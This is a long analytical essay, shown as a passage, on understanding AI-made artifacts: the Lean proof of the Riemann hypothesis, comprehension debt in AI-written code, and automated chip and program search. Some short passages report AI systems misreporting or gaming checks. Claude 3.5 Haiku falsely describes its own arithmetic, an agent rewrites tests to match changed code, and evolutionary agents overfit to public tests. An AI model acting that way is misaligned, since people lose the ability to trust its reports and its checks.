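*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This usually requires a proof assistant, and Lean is the most popular. An author writes a statement and its proof in Lean's language. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one. Readers therefore don't need to trust the person or AI system that wrote the proof, but they still need to know what it proves.

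In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can differ from the intended one. According to the theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number of 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version looks right but covers all "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. It is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement but will not accept any proof of it. An error that made the statement trivially true would be harder to notice. If the statement accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, it would cover no cases, and Lean would accept a trivial proof.

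The definitions behind a theorem can take much longer to read than its statement. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of it, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, which belong to none of the regular families. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. If the list left out a group, the theorem would be false and could not be proved. But the existence of a proof doesn't rule out a mistake that made the list too broad.

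Software can't fully check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. As *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) points out, a program can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement. If someone translates the original question into a second formal statement, that translation needs checking too, so at some point a person has to judge the meaning. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, therefore advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean even if AI writes it.

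### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers *s*. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of 1/2. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the hypothesis implies the distribution of prime numbers never strays too far from the expected pattern. Roughly, a zero with real part β would let the number of primes below *x* differ from its expected value by about *x* to the power β. When *x* is a trillion, that difference is about a million if β is 1/2 and a billion if β is 3/4.

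On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the hypothesis and a generalised version for a family of related functions. He released the proof as 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines in total, with no prose version. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge acknowledged that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics in the proof, so even the person who directed the work could not explain all of it.

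The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their reasons:

- The statement of the hypothesis comes from Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory have vetted it carefully.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
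- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof, which assumes set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

The generalised version needed more reading because Mathlib did not include its statement. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that one of the released files defines four further propositions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a page that states all five theorems and explains why they have their intended meaning.

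Checking the Riemann proof took little computing. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker took 28 minutes with 80 threads, and that the fastest took just over three minutes with 64. Compiling the code took longer and needed powerful machines. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic gave him access to one with 96 processor cores. Still, dozens of volunteers compiled the Riemann proof within a day, without needing to understand the argument.

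### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge chose to release only the Lean code for his proof. The figure of 250,000 pages, which many readers first heard as the proof's length, describes an unreleased attempt at a human-readable version. It comes from a footnote in his announcement, where he said he had generated the document for his own amusement. Romero (2026), for example, cited the figure in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, writing that the attempt had passed that length.

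On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. It came in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000. The compact edition is about 220 times shorter than the original. By the next day Rubinstein had compiled it and run it through six kernels, which all accepted it.

The proof's original length therefore came mostly from how Alpöge and Claude had written it. Alpöge had warned that it might contain many strange choices, and he expected short arguments to follow soon. Removing the unnecessary material took five days. Automated search often leaves such material behind, as in Thompson's tone circuit, where about half the cells could not affect the output.

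The number of lines is a poor guide to difficulty in other formal proofs too. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, describes a project that verified the Riemann hypothesis in Lean only for zeros up to a height of 10⁸. It took 240 million lines, or 66 million without documentation and blank lines, and over 240,000 hours of processor time. That is far more code than the proof of the whole hypothesis, for a much weaker result that nobody had doubted. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines, even though mathematicians had understood a proof since the 1990s.

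The shortest version may not be the easiest to understand. Sernau's readable edition is about four times as long as his compact one, presumably because readers benefit from steps and explanations that the kernel doesn't need. Length also depends on what Mathlib already contains, because an author can cite a library theorem in one line but has to prove a missing one in full. The shortest version so far is 76,000 lines, but a better proof could be much shorter, so this length doesn't measure how difficult the theorem is to explain.

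### What mathematicians can say about why it works

In the week after the release, Buzzard told *The Register*, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". But by the end of November, *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) had set out the argument in about 700 pages. It follows the order of Sernau's version but relies only on published mathematics, not on the Lean code. AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic helped with the drafting, reasoning and checking.

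The argument depends on a quantity *R*(*x*), which compares a weighted sum over the primes up to *x* with its expected value. If some zero had a real part greater than 1/2, *R*(*x*) would exceed *x*^(δ − 1/2) at arbitrarily large *x* for some small positive δ. To prove the hypothesis, it is therefore enough to show that, for every positive δ, *R*(*x*) eventually stays below a constant times *x*^(δ − 1/2). The proof doesn't need a lower bound on *R*(*x*).

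The proof finds the limit using automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions. We can picture a collection of them as arrows that span a box in a space with *D* dimensions. The proof estimates the size of this box in two ways.

The upper estimate comes from Hadamard's inequality, which limits the volume of a box to the product of its edge lengths. The proof passes the forms through a chain of *m* transformations called theta lifts. When *R*(*x*) is large, the limit on each edge becomes smaller, and every lift adds to this effect. The lower estimate comes from the product formula in number theory, which extends the fact that a nonzero whole number is at least 1 away from zero.

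On a logarithmic scale, the two estimates together give

*D*(*A* − 3*L*) ≤ *n*(*A* − *mP* + *L*) + 2*DI*₀

where *n* is the number of arrows, which is at most *D*. *A* is a scale common to both estimates, *L* and *I*₀ are error terms, and *P* is *R*(*x*) multiplied by a known factor, apart from some corrections. If *n* equals *D*, we can divide by *D* and cancel *A*, which leaves

*mP* ≤ 4*L* + 2*I*₀

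The limit on *P* therefore gets lower as the chain gets longer. The proof uses a chain of about √*x* lifts, and dividing by √*x* gives the −1/2 in the exponent.

This account shows what some parts of the proof contribute and what would happen if they changed. For example, if the errors stayed the same but the chain had only about *x*^(1/3) lifts, the argument would rule out only zeros with real parts above 2/3.

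The hard part is proving that the errors are small enough. The final step, from the limit on *R*(*x*) to the zeros, takes about seven of Liu's 700 pages. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), also identifies the arithmetic that produces the limit as the difficult part.

Shorter accounts of the argument leave out parts of its arithmetic. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but states that it does not derive a key arithmetic bound. Mathematicians can therefore describe the strategy briefly, but they don't yet have a brief explanation of why its hardest estimates hold.

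Another test of understanding is whether people can apply the method to something new. Alpöge predicted when he released the proof that it would extend to the zeta functions of other number systems. On 29 November, Liu and Axiom separately posted extensions to two large families of these functions. According to McBurnett, Axiom's result is still conditional on three published theorems. The extensions suggest that the main idea is reusable. However, Liu and Axiom both used AI systems, so it is hard to tell how much of the understanding was human.

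It is also hard to say whether the proof supports the level claim, that understanding an artifact takes more effort than producing it. Alpöge dated the first idea to 6 October, about six weeks before the release, and Liu's account appeared about ten days after the release. But Liu had Sernau's version to work from, and writing out a complete proof is only part of explaining it. Most specialists had barely started reading by early December. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk by the number theorist Jack Thorne.

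### Hundreds of proofs at once

The Riemann proof attracted so much attention that people quickly volunteered to check, shorten and explain it, but most AI-written proofs don't attract that much. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. If each manuscript took a specialist a week to understand, one person would need about fourteen years to understand them all. Some may deserve much less than a week and others much more, but the budget claim is plausible for most of them, because few people will devote that much time to a minor result.

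The checking was also incomplete. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) counts 162 papers with proofs verified in Lean. Buzzard, writing on Xena, counts 290 results that came with some Lean code, but notes that the code for about 38 of them doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more. Buzzard had no reason to think that further tests would fail, but nobody had run them systematically. OpenAI has since retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

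A short AI-written proof would be much easier to read. If an AI system disproved a conjecture with a five-page counterexample, a specialist could read it in one sitting, which nobody can do with 17 million lines, and would have a definite object to examine. The paper could still be puzzling if it didn't explain how anyone would think of the construction. If the researchers who ran the system simplified the argument before publishing it, readers would start with a version that people had already worked through. Alpöge released the Riemann proof without waiting to simplify it, which may be partly why it was so long. Its length is therefore a poor guide to how readable other AI-written proofs will be.

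### What proofs are for

In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which mathematicians read the proof, criticise it, simplify it and use its ideas elsewhere. DeMillo and Lipton now apply this argument to the October release. They object that the formal statement may not match the original problem, that the checking software may be faulty, and that even a correct proof is of little use if nobody can learn from it. They say a Lean check conveys a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified".

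Their concern about faulty software has some basis. In the summer of 2026, people found that Lean would accept certain false proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about number sequences. An independent checker, nanoda, also missed the errors. However, nanoda was only one of several checkers used on the Riemann proof, and two others came with proofs of their own reliability. Experts had also been able to inspect the proof's statement in Mathlib.

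Human-readable proofs are no safer from error. On the same day as Alpöge's release, a blog announced a rival 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. About ninety people, working with AI coding agents, formalized the proof in Lean. McBurnett recounts that they found 293 statements that were false as printed and one step that was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so the argument assumed what it set out to prove.

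*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) concludes that the 1979 paper was right to call acceptance a social process but wrong about where it would lead. By 2026 mathematicians trusted Lean's kernel and argued about whether the formal statement was correct. For example, dozens of people helped certify the Riemann proof, but they examined the statement and the software instead of following the argument.

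The objection about usefulness is harder to answer. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be shareable and intelligible. A reader who follows such a proof has reasons to believe the theorem that don't depend on anyone else's word. Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted a proof has to rely on the software and the people who built it. Readers can repeat the check on their own computers, but this only gives them another report that the proof is correct and doesn't show them why the theorem holds.

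This objection applied fully to the 17 million lines when Alpöge released them. It applies less to Liu's version, which a specialist can read, though it is still 700 pages long. An unreadable proof lacks much of what mathematicians want from a proof, but DeMillo and Lipton's claim that it has effectively no use is too strong. Hundreds of existing theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates notes, and a correct proof confirms all of them whether or not anyone understands it. DeMillo and Lipton give such gains little weight because nobody systematically goes through the literature deleting the condition. But a mathematician who needs one of these theorems can now use it without the assumption.

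### Who should do the explaining

The mathematician Terence Tao described this situation three months before the Riemann proof. His *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) divides problem-solving into five stages. Someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, and someone writes a clear account of it. Other mathematicians then digest the result and use it in their own work. Finally, textbook authors absorb it into the standard theory, often with a better proof than the original.

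AI has made the first two stages much faster. Tao cites a test called First Proof, in which four AI systems tried ten unpublished research problems. For seven of them, expert referees considered at least one solution correct and well written, needing at most minor revisions. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can verify, explain and digest them. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for the later stages. He suggests that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on their result shouldn't publish it. In his view, a proof that nobody can properly explain is incomplete even after formal verification.

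By that standard, the Riemann proof was incomplete on the day of its release, and Liu, Rubinstein and others have since been completing it. Tao's proposal would reward such work. This would not by itself reduce the effort needed to understand a proof, but it could persuade more mathematicians to make that effort. His rule also has a drawback, because if Alpöge had followed it, other people could not have started shortening and explaining the proof until he had mastered it.

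Some mathematicians expect AI to do much of the explaining too. McBurnett describes an essay in which Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT imagine AI agents turning a large library of machine-found results into forms suited to people, with mathematicians acting as interpreters. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a physics paper, proposes a more gradual approach. Researchers would rederive manageable pieces of a long machine-written proof by familiar methods, perhaps with AI help, and what they learned might lead to a simpler proof.

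The first weeks after the Riemann proof give this view some support. Claude helped Sernau's team remove more than 99 per cent of the lines, and AI models helped write nearly all the accounts that followed, including a 73-page version by Jimmie Adriazola that lists the steps still taken on trust. Shortening a formal proof suits AI well because a program can confirm after every change that the proof still works and count the remaining lines. No comparable test exists for whether an explanation helps a reader.

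Tao finds that current AI systems often explain trivial steps at length and rush through, or even obscure, the most interesting ones. He also worries that a polished AI account may present every step as equally easy, making it pleasant to read but hard to learn from. In a proof written by a person, readers can tell which parts were difficult from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma.

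Speed can also be a disadvantage when AI systems build libraries that others will depend on. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal languages, but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Future authors may build on definitions like those behind Axiom's classification theorem before anyone has read them, and would then inherit any mistakes.

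## Software written by AI

AI agents write software in the same languages as human programmers, with named functions and comments. *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (2026) graded the Python in 5,027 files written by three agents, using a six-level scale like those in language exams. More than 90 per cent of the constructs were at the two basic levels and less than 1 per cent at the highest, much as in code written by people. A programmer with basic Python could therefore read most of the lines. Thompson's circuit and the trained networks had no comparably readable form. If understanding also falls behind production in software, unreadable code can't be the only cause.

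### Comprehension debt

Comprehension debt is the gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it anyone understands. In *Comprehension Debt*, Osmani (2026) argues that AI tools are widening this gap and that it will eventually cause problems for teams. The name adapts "technical debt", programmers' term for design shortcuts that make later work harder. Programmers notice technical debt when builds slow down and changes become awkward, but they can miss comprehension debt because code that nobody understands can still be tidy and pass all its tests.

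Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before merging it into the shared code. The colleague may catch mistakes and learns what the change does. Osmani argues that this worked because senior engineers could review code faster than junior engineers could write it. Junior engineers with AI tools can now generate code faster than senior engineers can review it, so reviewers either fall behind or approve changes they haven't understood.

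The essay's main example of the consequences comes from Storey (2026), who calls a team's loss of shared understanding "cognitive debt". By the seventh week of a project, a team of students could no longer make simple changes without breaking something, and none of them could explain why they had designed the system as they had. This is Storey's account of a single team, and students can have the same problems without AI.

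### Experiments on programmers' understanding

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method unaided and another with an AI chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The experimenter then planted errors, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, in both solutions and in a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had to find the errors, which they had not known they would be asked to do.

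| Code | Average time to write | Errors found | Estimated time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written unaided | 24 min 41 s | 88.5% | 32.5 s |
| Written with AI | 14 min 31 s | 80.0% | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | – | 66.9% | 87.2 s |

Using the chatbot saved participants about ten minutes of writing, and searching for errors then took them only half a minute longer (2 min 33 s instead of 2 min 3 s). For programs this small, the loss of understanding offset little of the time saved, though participants also missed more errors.

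The result for unseen code may matter more for large projects. When people write all the code, every line has an author who knows it, at least for a while. Code that an agent writes alone is new to everyone on the team, though it need not be harder to read than a colleague's. Authors have an advantage partly because they remember what they wrote. Participants said they had remembered the original for 59.3 per cent of the errors they found in their own code, compared with 34.3 per cent in the AI-assisted code.

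Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied what programmers learn while using AI. They gave 52 developers two tasks that required an unfamiliar Python library, and gave a randomly chosen half of the developers an AI assistant. The assistant made no significant difference to speed. On a quiz about the library that both groups took afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, probably because the unaided developers had run into more errors and had to fix them.

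Scores within the AI group depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four developers who left all the coding to it finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Two who had it generate the code and then asked questions about the result took 24 minutes and scored 86 per cent. Understanding the code seems to have taken them less than five extra minutes, but this is weak evidence because it comes from only two people, who chose this approach themselves.

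In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The agent users produced more accurate websites in less time, but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

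They did clearly worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was questions about how the website would behave if a given piece of code changed, which come closest to testing understanding in the sense used here. But each student answered at most three of these, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Balepur and colleagues then gave the students twenty minutes to add a new way of winning, coloured symbols and a reset button, and everyone now had only the chatbot. The agent users did slightly better because they started from more complete websites. They did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, so good code had partly made up for not understanding it.

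All three experiments used small tasks, and their AI models were well behind the best available in late 2026. Newer models write code faster and might explain it better. Three of Oertel's participants saw little difference in understanding on tasks this small but expected a difference in larger programs, which none of the experiments tested.

### More code, or code that takes longer to review?

The total time spent reviewing code can rise because each line takes longer to review or because there are more lines. Only the first would mean that AI-written code is harder to understand.

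In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the monthly volume was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

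The company kept up mostly by moving review to software, as Monperrus recommends. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Given the growth in volume, these figures imply that people commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, and that the number no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

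He and colleagues also compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, to estimate whether each took longer to review. The AI-written ones took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to merging and attracted about 9 per cent more comments, but went through no more rounds of revision. If every pull request took 20 per cent longer, the total would rise from 3.1 to about 3.7 times the old level, with most of the increase still coming from volume.

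Even the 20 per cent is uncertain, because it measures elapsed time rather than hours of reading. Other studies disagree about the direction of the effect:

- *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review with AI-generated code.
- *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every month studied.

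A pull request that is merged faster isn't necessarily easier to read, since reviewers may not have read it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of agents' pull requests in popular repositories, although some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

Some much larger figures probably reflect time spent waiting for a reviewer. *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?*, a report by Faros, which sells engineering analytics, puts the median time in review 441.5 per cent higher at high AI adoption than at low. Suppose a team can review ten pull requests a day and twelve arrive. After twenty working days, forty are waiting, and a new one waits four days even though each takes as long to read as before. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) divides the duration of a review by the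 number of changed lines, which corrects for the size of the change but still includes waiting time.

A feature can also take more effort to understand because it has more lines, even if each line is no harder to read. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) summarises research that found agents' code more redundant than people's. If an agent used 150 lines where a person would use 100, a reader would have 50 per cent more to read. Balepur and colleagues found that agent users with shorter programs understood them better, which fits this explanation.

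None of these studies tested the growth claim, because none measured how the cost of understanding changes with a program's size. They support the budget claim better. The company that He and colleagues studied set no limit on spending for AI coding tools, yet by the end about a third of its pull requests had no human review.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

A program can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who must maintain it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a test of whether AI coding agents write code that maintainers would merge. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, recruited more than 20 developers who maintain open-source projects. They wrote tasks for their own projects and the criteria for judging solutions. Besides correct behaviour, the criteria cover style, the quality of the agent's own tests, and whether the agent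 changed only what it needed to.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced harder tasks in October. Each solution's score is a weighted total of the criteria, but a solution that fails any essential criterion gets zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 45.5 per cent, compared with 54.6 per cent on the previous version. A solution can pass the essential criteria and still lose marks, so these scores are not the share of changes that maintainers would merge.

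Many of the new criteria test for things that the instructions don't mention. For example, the instructions may describe a bug in one part of the code when a similar part has the same bug. A thorough agent would fix both, but tests of only the reported bug would pass even if the agent fixed just that one.

Human code doesn't always meet this standard either. In 80 per cent of the tasks, Cognition's model solution differs from the change the project merged, and its audits often found overlooked cases in the merged versions. In one audit, an AI agent found a security flaw in a project's existing code.

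Merge rates are harder to interpret. Lines, in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*, reports that AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the rate of human ones. He and colleagues found almost no difference when they compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, but they caution that merge rates are a poor measure of quality once reviewers become lenient.

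### Libraries, tests and explanations on request

Programmers have long relied on libraries they never read. One of Oertel's tasks, taken from a public Java library, required a function that removes a line break from the end of a text. Anyone who uses the library's version only needs to know what it does. If it fails in an unusual case, they can report the fault to people who know the code, and other users may already have found it. Code that an agent writes for one company may have no other users and nobody who knows it.

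The comparison with libraries still works for AI-written components that do one clearly defined job, because a team can replace such a component if its requirements change. It works less well for rules specific to a business, such as how an invoice depends on the type of customer. When the business changes those rules, someone has to know where the program applies them and what else depends on them.

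Another reply is that tests and specifications can stand in for understanding. Osmani objects that people can't test for behaviour they haven't thought of, such as an item turning completely transparent when a user drags it. When requirements change, an agent may alter the program and then update hundreds of tests to match. Passing tests then show that the program and tests agree, but someone still has to decide whether each test should have changed. Even with a formal proof, people have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant.

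More detailed specifications would help, but they take time to write. FrontierCode's developers spent more than 40 hours on each task. Much of that time went into making a reusable benchmark, so specifying an ordinary change would take less. Still, the figure suggests that writing down an expert's unstated expectations takes a lot of time.

The evidence on failures is mixed. As human review declined at the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, which suggests no sudden drop in quality, but this measure misses unnoticed defects and those fixed without undoing the original change. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites Faros data showing 242.7 per cent more incidents per pull request at high AI adoption than at low. The teams may also have differed in other ways, so AI may not be the cause of the difference.

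Phoenix (2026), in *Comprehension Debt Is Refinanceable*, accepts that the gap is growing but argues that teams should make it easy to regain an understanding of their code instead of trying to maintain that understanding. A programmer who needs to change some code can ask an AI system to explain or rewrite it. The behavior of the two developers who questioned Shen and Tamkin's assistant after it had written their code is consistent with this argument. So is the result of a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, which found no measurable maintenance penalty for developers who later extended AI-assisted code.

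An explanation of code is easier to check than a language model's account of its own reasoning, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's false description of how it added two numbers. A programmer can compare the explanation with the code, change a line and run the program. But code often doesn't record why someone chose one design over another, and an AI system can only guess at reasons nobody wrote down. Storey therefore recommends documenting the reason for each change, and suggests that teams require at least one person to fully understand each change before release.

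Explanation on request is riskiest when the AI system can't find the fault. Six of Oertel's participants described getting stuck in a loop of running generated code, pasting the error message back into the chat and receiving new code that also failed. A team in that position has to work through unfamiliar code by hand, possibly while customers wait. How much Phoenix's approach saves depends on how often this happens in large systems, which none of these studies measured.

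## Overseeing designs found by automated search

If a company wants to use a program or circuit that nobody can explain, its engineers have to limit the risk in ways that take less work than a full explanation. Recent work on radio chips and program search shows that the difficulty of doing this depends partly on what the search produces.

### Radio chips that their designers cannot explain

Radio chips contain passive parts, which are metal shapes that filter signals, combine them or carry them between circuits. Engineers usually choose a familiar shape, such as a spiral, and adjust its dimensions. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University instead divides the available area into small tiles and uses a search algorithm to choose which ones to fill with metal. In 2024, the group used a neural network to predict how each layout would behave, which is much faster than simulating it. A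 newsletter item, *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips*, reports that the method designed a chip 300 micrometres square in about 6 minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods. The 6 minutes presumably excludes training the network. The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* quotes Sengupta on the results: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

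*This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes similar work by Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California. Their program starts from a simple shape, adds or removes metal at random, simulates the result, and keeps the change if performance improves. It uses no machine learning. Design work that takes expert teams six months to a year now takes days, or at most two weeks. A commercial factory has made the chips. Chenna said, "we do not have any explanation for why these geometries work".

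Engineers can use a metal circuit part found by automated search without understanding its layout. Because the part has no transistors, it responds to signals in a fixed way, and measurements of how much signal it passes and reflects at each frequency describe its effect on the rest of the circuit. Few other products of automated search have such a complete specification.

### Program search with readable results

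*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how Google's AlphaEvolve searches for computer programs. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores candidates. AlphaEvolve takes earlier programs from a database and uses language models to modify them. It compiles and scores the new versions, then adds the best correct ones to the database. To maintain variety, it can evolve several populations separately or keep good programs of different lengths and complexities.

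*ResearchEVO* (2026) points out that AlphaEvolve returns only the winning code. A programmer can read this code, but people still have to work out what it means. People also do much of the work before the search starts. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months finding the unstated constraints and the scoring rules that would lead the search to valid solutions. This effort is part of the cost of producing the code, but it also gives the experts a better idea of what they want.

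*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write programs that predict how people and language models play a repeated game. The researchers studied the simplest programs that fitted the data well rather than the ones that fitted best. They still treated each program only as a hypothesis about how the players decide, because even a readable program can predict a player's moves without choosing them the way the player does.

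### Restricting the search to analysable designs

An overseer can try to avoid the problem by allowing only designs that people know how to analyse. Thompson and Layzell, who studied the tone circuit, give arguments for and against this restriction. A restricted search considers fewer designs, some of them already known to work, and established techniques can analyse the result. But an unrestricted search may find better designs, from which people can learn new principles. Automated search is also most useful where conventional design struggles, so conventional rules may exclude the best answers.

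They also argued that unconventional designs may be easier for evolution to improve in small steps. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993), in *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, made a similar argument about robot controllers. They preferred evolving networks of simple units to evolving high-level programs, even if both could produce the same behaviour. A small change to a high-level program can alter its behaviour drastically, which leaves the search with fewer gradual routes to a good design.

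Some restrictions make designs valid without making them understandable. *Inverse Design of Electromagnetic Structures via Local Geometry Parameterization* (2026) considers radio parts with three metal layers and two layers of vias, the vertical connections between them. Each tile of the layout has five places that can be filled or empty, giving 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A via needs metal above and below it, so only 13 of the 32 are valid. A grid of 100 tiles then has 13¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹¹¹, layouts instead of about 10¹⁵⁰. This makes the search much smaller, but most of the remaining layouts would still look random to an engineer. Chenna's program also allows only layouts that factories can make, and he still can't explain the results.

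It is unclear how much performance would be lost by restricting the search to analysable designs. Hashemi, who has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, says that Chenna's program produces better designs than he could, but nobody ran the same search on the same task with and without a rule favouring understandable layouts. Clune and colleagues did make such a comparison with their eight-pixel networks, and the wiring penalty that made the networks more modular also slightly improved their performance. Those networks were tiny and their task divided neatly into halves, so the result may not carry over to radio parts.

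### Testing against a specification

Testing requires no explanation, but a limited number of tests can easily miss a rare failure. If a design fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, then

probability of seeing no failure in *n* trials = (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

A design that fails once in a million operations has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 100,000 tests. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, an engineer needs about three million tests. These figures hold only if the tests resemble actual use. If the failure occurs only in conditions the tests leave out, running more of them won't reveal it.

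Short tests can also miss slow failures. The five-second tests in the search for the tone circuit, for example, could not have revealed a fault that took an hour to develop.

Automated search makes testing less reliable in another way, because it selects designs that do well on the tests. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, studied four systems that work much like AlphaEvolve. They took programs that the systems had improved on the public tests for programming contests and rescored them on the contests' private tests. Two systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30 per cent of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same problem. The final check should therefore use tests that played no part in the search.

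The same applies when a neural network replaces a simulator. In *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion*, Dreossi, Bryant and colleagues (2026) generate two-layer radio parts in seconds. They report an average error of 0.77 decibels, but this is the difference between the target and another network's prediction of how the part will behave. In *K-TRAIL*, Saha, Newell and colleagues (2026) show a layout in which one extra pixel of metal substantially changes the response. Neural networks tend to smooth over such abrupt changes, so a search can settle on a layout that performs well only in the network's predictions. Saha and colleagues therefore keep a full simulation as the final check.

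### Answering only the safety questions

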